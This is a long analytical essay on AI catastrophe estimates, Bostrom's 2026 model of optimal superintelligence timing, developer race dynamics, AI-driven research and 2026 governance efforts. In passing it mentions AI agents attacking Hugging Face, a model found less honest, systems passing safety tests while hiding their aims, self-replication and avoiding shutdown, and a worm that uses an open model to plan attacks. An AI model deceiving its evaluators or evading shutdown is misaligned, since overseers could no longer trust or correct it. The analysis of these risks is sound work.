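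The institute's report, published in 2024, identified one especially informative question about the near future. It was whether METR or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would have made the sceptics more worried, and a no would have reassured the others. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the gap. (The agents that attacked Hugging Face did part of this, but OpenAI's staff could still stop them.)

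The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether such outcomes could happen this century.

In surveys, AI researchers give figures between the two. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%, although a catastrophe can't be more likely to happen from one particular cause than from any cause. Different people answered the two versions,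 but the gap suggests that many of these numbers are rough impressions.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, so many of those who weren't very worried about AI takeover had never heard one of the main arguments for expecting it. This is a reason not to treat the median researcher's estimate as a considered judgment of that argument, though it isn't evidence that the argument is right.

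### Surgery or Russian roulette

Someone who puts the risk at 10% still has to decide whether 10% is too high. Roman Yampolskiy has likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player who puts the gun down is safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it instead to dangerous surgery for a heart patient, who might die in the operation tomorrow but will die of the disease before long without it. He reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked out how to reverse ageing could save most of them.

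He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching now increases average life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success gave them only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

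The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should launch at such a risk. A patient with a failing heart might accept a dangerous operation today if there were no alternative, but would wait if a better surgeon was arriving next month.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year before the launch, one person in 40 dies. After a successful launch, one in 1,400 does. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the risk falls during that year by more than

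(1 − risk)/40 − 1/1,400

The first part is the chance that someone who would have benefited from the launch dies during the wait. It shrinks as the risk of failure rises, because people lose nothing by missing a launch that would have failed. The second part counts the year spent waiting as a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of the lifespan at stake.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a fifth each year.

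| Years waited | Risk if launched then | Fall in risk over the next year | Fall needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 points | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 25.6% | 5.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 6 | 13.1% | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 7 | 10.5% | 2.1 points | 2.2 points |

The best time to launch is after about seven years. Bostrom's exact formula, in which the risk falls continuously, is

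t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and r is −ln(1 − 0.2), or 0.223. These values give a wait of 7.3 years and a risk at launch of 9.8%. About 17% of people die during the wait. The chance that someone alive today reaches the new era is 75%, compared with 50% if developers launched at once and 64% if they waited 17.5 years, until the risk fell to 1%.

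The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are consistent with this result. For a starting risk of 50%, they give a wait of 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year, and the example lies between the two.

| Fall in risk each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
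| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |

(A cell not shown here, for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, seems to contain a slip. It has 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

People should wait longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because they don't need long if it is very fast and gain little by waiting if it is very slow. If waiting is worthwhile at all, the risk at which they should launch depends on the speed of safety research, not on the starting risk. For example, if the risk falls by a fifth each year, people should launch when it reaches 9.8%, whether it began at 50% or 90%, though they will wait longer if it began at 90%.

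### When the answer is never

Pessimists can get "never launch" from the same model by assuming that failure is nearly certain and that research barely helps. With no safety progress, never launching is optimal if the risk is above 97%. MIRI's estimate of more than 90% isn't necessarily high enough, since an immediate launch is still optimal at 95%. And if a 99% risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the optimal choice is to wait 58 years and then launch at a risk of about 93%. Yudkowsky and Soares would hardly agree to that, so their disagreement with Bostrom is about values as well as probabilities.

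Valuing future years slightly less makes never launching the better choice at a much lower risk of failure. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3%, which means that a year of life counts for 3% less for each year it lies in the future. A lifespan of 1,400 years is then worth much less than 35 times one of 40 years, and the highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch would be twice as good, that limit rises to about 72%.

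Bostrom also allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, which suggests that they value the years they already expect more than additional ones. When he includes this, along with discounting and a better life afterwards, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of 8.4 years. That is close to the 9.4 years in the simple model, because caution and discounting lengthen the wait by roughly as much as the better life shortens it. His results are therefore fairly stable if safety research makes good progress, but very unstable otherwise.

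### Pausing near the end

So far Bostrom has assumed that people could launch superintelligence today and that research reduces the risk at a constant rate. He then divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, so researchers have to practise on weaker systems. The second begins once a system is ready and lasts until developers deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the second phase, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them, and to slow down later as they run out of easier problems.

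In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which ends just as the rate drops from 25% to 5%. By then the risk is about 20%.

If developers could also bring AGI forward in this scenario, the best choice would be to skip the five years of preparation and still pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but the benefits would arrive five years earlier, when about an eighth more of today's population would still be alive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than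 good.

The advice to hurry depends on that burst of safety progress, and the rates are Bostrom's assumptions. The laboratories' experience so far only partly supports the idea of such a burst. OpenAI's testers found by examining GPT-6.1 Astra itself that it was less honest than its predecessor. The company cancelled it and had a replacement on sale about seven weeks later. But Jan Leike's team at Anthropic had advanced models to work with throughout 2025 and still made little progress on supervising tasks that have no clear right answer. Having a finished system to study probably helps people fix faults they can detect, but it may help much less if the system hides its aims.

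A late pause is also hard to time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 445* that pausing may make sense only at the very end, which he thinks is inherently risky, and that critics might compare it to catching a falling knife. Bostrom acknowledges that any lead the front-runner has is a matter of months, so it could hardly pause for 1.3 years unless its rivals did too.

### What safety tests add

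In the last version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Developers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk therefore passes four times out of five.

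A single test result can change the estimated risk a lot. If developers ran one test at the start, a pass would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Two passes would lower it to about 12%. Developers should therefore decide in advance which results would justify a launch, rather than fix a date. They would launch early if the system kept passing and hold back if it kept failing. Bostrom notes that this is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

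In this model, a dangerous system is likely to fail these tests. If it recognised them and behaved well, as MIRI expects, the estimate would stay at 50% however many tests developers ran. The model shows how valuable informative tests would be, but developers and the pessimists disagree about whether any are available for such a system.

### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Häggström has written about AI risk for years and names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his views. He objects that Bostrom's paper counts only the welfare of people alive today. If everyone died, the model would count the loss of about eight billion remaining lifespans and nothing for the generations that would have followed. Bostrom says openly that he has set those generations aside, but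 Häggström still holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

Even people alive now want things that the model leaves out. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Another critic thought the choice of moral theory had decided the answer in advance. By the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have staked everything on a remote chance of living forever.

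Even a modest concern for future generations would justify a considerably longer wait. One reader proposed letting people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, that would allow a wait of about 15 years instead of seven, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 10% to under 2%.

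A further objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, a 96% chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 96% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. The model ranks both above never launching. Most people would find the second option monstrous and might well dislike the first for similar reasons.

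Häggström thinks a large majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, let alone a 20% or 95% chance. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but it explains why people's interests would conflict. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, someone with ten years left to live would do best with a launch after about two years, at a risk of 31%. Someone with sixty years left would do best by waiting nine years, until the risk was about 7%. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

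In the online discussion, Bostrom told several critics that counting only existing people could be one part of a more plausible view, and that he thinks each part is worth working out separately. He said he would not argue that it is the correct view, or the one he endorses all things considered. He also said that people care about their children, which favours waiting, but also about their parents, which favours hurrying. As for the patient's wishes, he said that someone can analyse the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient.

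Those are fair answers to the charge that Bostrom ignores other values, but he often drops the condition. In the abstract, he likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery without adding that this is true only for someone who cares about nothing except the lifespans and welfare of people now alive. He also gives little attention to other ways of saving those people. He calculates that if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, although he agreed with a critic that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

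### Bostrom in 2014 and 2026

Many readers were surprised because Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to persuade people that extinction would be uniquely bad. *Superintelligence* (2014) ends by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal and secular point of view. The book also mentions that people who cared only about those already alive would have more reason to hurry, since nearly everyone now living would otherwise be dead within a century. The 2026 paper works out that remark in detail. Bostrom had planned to add an analysis that counted future generations, but he set it aside because the paper was getting too long, and he admits he may never write it.

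Bostrom hasn't concluded that superintelligence is safe, but he worries more than most of his critics that people might never build it. One way a pause could go wrong, he says, is by becoming a permanent ban. When he raised a similar worry a few years earlier, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that too much caution was a real danger but a far smaller one than too little, as *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reports. Bensinger added that people concerned about extinction generally want humanity to build AGI one day.

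Some people welcome a move away from the older argument for slowing AI down, which rests on the belief that threats to human existence deserve extraordinary moral weight. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces that belief to Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and disputes it as a reason to slow AI down.

How long people should wait depends far more on whether they count future generations than on any dispute about the probability of catastrophe. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, though Häggström was also uneasy about politicians taking that literally. About 62 million people die each year. By Bostrom's standard, a year's delay that reduced the risk by only a millionth of a point would be worthwhile even if superintelligence could have saved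 all of them. In the 2026 model, which leaves out future generations, a year's delay is worthwhile at a risk near 10% only if it reduces that risk by more than two percentage points.

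## Whether developers and governments can slow down

Bostrom assumes in all his waiting times that a developer who is ready to launch can wait. Other plans for keeping control rest on the same assumption. Carlsmith wants developers to stay at a useful level of capability for a while, Russell and Tegmark want nobody to go beyond certain points without a proof, and the laboratories say they will stop if a test goes badly. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but it already had another model on sale. Stopping for two years while rivals carried on would be much harder.

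### Why each developer may carry on

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both would rather pause together than race. But if B pauses, A gets 8 by continuing and only 6 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by pausing. So A does better by continuing no matter what B does. The same is true of B, so they race and get 2 each. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

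Suppose the two developers agree to pause and let inspectors in. The inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other developer to resume, and both then end up with 2. Cheating is worth 8(1 − q) + 2q = 8 − 6q on average, which is less than the 6 from keeping to the pause if q is above one third. The inspectors can therefore miss almost two thirds of cheats and still make cheating a losing choice. But if winning the race were worth 20 instead of 8, they would have to catch at least 78% of cheats. Inspections therefore need to be more reliable when developers think a small lead is more likely to become decisive.

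The choice also depends on how dangerous each developer thinks the technology is. If continuing alone carried a 50% chance of a disaster worth 0 to everyone, its expected value would be only 4, and each developer would pause if it was sure the other would too. A rival that put the risk at 1% would still continue. Disagreement about the danger can therefore keep developers in a race, even if none of them is reckless by its own estimate.

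### How much AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead decisive, because a developer with slightly better AI could use it to improve faster than its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work had reached AL5.

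This share has risen very fast, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The rest probably goes faster too, since AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI rate AI's work. The company has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace, though METR's very uncertain November estimate comes close to one.

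Anthropic's figures also suggest how little of its agents' work people review. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. In one week in July, safety work got about 6% of the computing power used for AI research. Anthropic calls that estimate conservative, but it is far below the large share that Carlsmith's plan requires.

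Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. But each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. In their basic model, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

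a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of more capable AI on that rate, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, so the total is 0.8. When algorithms become twice as efficient, new improvements arrive about 74% faster. Because that is less than double, the percentage growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, b would be 1.6 and the total 1.2, and the growth rate would instead rise by about 15% with each doubling.

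Researchers using the Epoch Capabilities Index estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the increase at roughly 9% a point since coding agents arrived, and think it has been rising. At 9% a point, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and at 15%, about four times. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it can't establish how close the threshold is.

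A shortage of computing power for experiments or of data for models could keep progress below the threshold. AI may also help with the engineering but not with the judgement that research needs, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects this last obstacle to disappear. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he considers AI research "much less intellectually demanding" than proving the Riemann hypothesis. That may be so, but Claude had an exact goal when working on the hypothesis, while in AI research someone has to decide which questions are worth asking.

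Cunningham and colleagues also point out that full automation wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, since ideas could become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. But even a temporary burst of progress could put one developer well ahead, so fear of such a burst is enough to drive a race.

### What developers have said and done

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that follows this rule avoids pausing while its rival continues, which would give it 0 and the rival 8. But if two closely matched developers both follow the rule, neither will pause. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by about two months, so it will still accept a short delay on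 its own.

In July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it, and says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace deliberately. Clark, who prints the text in *Import AI 467*, calls the situation a "giant collective action problem". The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helped it attract so many senior signatures.

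In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further. It proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* describes his aim as coordinated slowdowns that leave more time for safety. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This is the easiest of the three steps for a company to take alone because it need not slow the company down much. It could also make coordination across the industry easier if rivals trust the evaluators and learn what they find.

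On 22 November Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". TheWrap quotes him as saying that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". He rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and the only task is to make it safe. In a later post he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

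Outsiders could in principle check a rule like Zuckerberg's, but limiting only the share of computing power used for research might not slow anything. A company that cut research from 50% of its computing power to 20% while tripling the total would have a fifth more for research than before. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian favors an immediate halt to training new frontier models and negotiations with China to make the halt international.

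### What governments have done

On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the names of recent US initiatives can mislead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same day, for example, covers the AI that companies are building now.

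Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. None of these commitments sets a level of risk at which a company must stop training. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

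By early December the accord was still voluntary, but it now had some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold their first board committee meetings by then. Auditors could eventually supply the verification a joint slowdown needs, but only if rivals or a government can see their findings and the companies agree on how to respond to them.

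The United States and China have also agreed to a new dialogue on AI, which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's September report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would take the dialogue forward there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. According to China's account of the meeting, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi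 said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says the agreement does not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The two governments have so far discussed how to use AI and how to handle accidents, but neither has agreed to develop it more slowly.

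Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to stop first while seeking international agreements. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill.

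*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Most people would call that AGI, and a court might decide that some systems now on sale qualify. Ball raised this difficulty with Tegmark. A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the danger the sponsors describe, but nobody has a reliable test for that ability.

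The Sanders-Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. After the November midterms, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His allies would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

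### A worldwide halt or slower development

MIRI wants an international halt. Its researchers published a draft agreement in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discusses the same measures, along with inspections.

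Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a large secret training run because it needs so much equipment. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days and draws roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Using only 100 chips would be easier to hide, but the run would take 79 years.

Better algorithms would weaken this check. The computing needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If the computing needed for the run in the example fell as much, about 143 chips could finish it in a month seven years later. A fixed cap would then no longer prevent dangerous training, so governments would have to keep lowering it or stop the research that makes training more efficient. MIRI wants to restrict research for this reason, but inspectors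 can't detect research by looking for power lines, as they can with large data centers. Informants and interviews with researchers might help, though they would miss more violations than counting chips would. China is also building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to its factories as well as to American sales records.

Slower, verified development would let companies keep training stronger models, but only after each one had passed agreed tests. It would need much of the same chip tracking as a halt, along with evaluators inside the laboratories and someone with the authority to stop a run. Companies and governments would find it easier to accept than a halt because they could keep profiting from better models. But it would be harder to police, because inspectors would have to tell permitted training runs from forbidden ones, whereas a halt would forbid all large runs.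 Every participant would also stay close to the frontier and could get ahead quickly by breaking the agreement. MIRI's more basic objection is that a system might pass the tests while hiding its aims.

Neither policy would recall models that people have already downloaded. Clark describes an experimental computer worm that runs an openly available 2025 model on the machines it infects and uses that model to plan further attacks. The model fits on a single chip, and about 37% of full attacks succeeded in the researchers' tests. Governments would have to defend against such programs even if nobody trained another frontier model.

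Both policies could also concentrate power. Bourgon thinks anyone who controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else, which gives governments a strong motive to exempt their own projects. A halt with no exemptions avoids this if it holds, but it still requires an authority that can inspect the world's large computers. Slower development could leave a few approved companies in charge of the most capable systems. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, who has opened an investigation into several AI companies, has warned them against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

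People would also lose benefits while they waited. Bourgon accepts that a superintelligence people could steer would do enormous good, and Bostrom's argument that delay leads to deaths applies to both a halt and slower development. But some of the benefits don't depend on superintelligence. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models under a halt, and under slower development they would also get better ones, but later.

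To illustrate Bostrom's warning about badly run pauses, suppose governments banned large training runs for three years. Meanwhile, chip factories kept doubling the world's stock of AI chips each year, and researchers kept making algorithms about 2.5 times more efficient each year, the average rate implied by the 700-fold figure. The first run after the ban could use eight times as many chips about 17 times as efficiently, making it effectively more than 100 times larger than the last run before the ban. Developers would then be taking one very large step instead of a series of small ones. To avoid this, they would have to scale up training runs gradually after the ban, but the companies with the most idle chips would have the most to gain from refusing.
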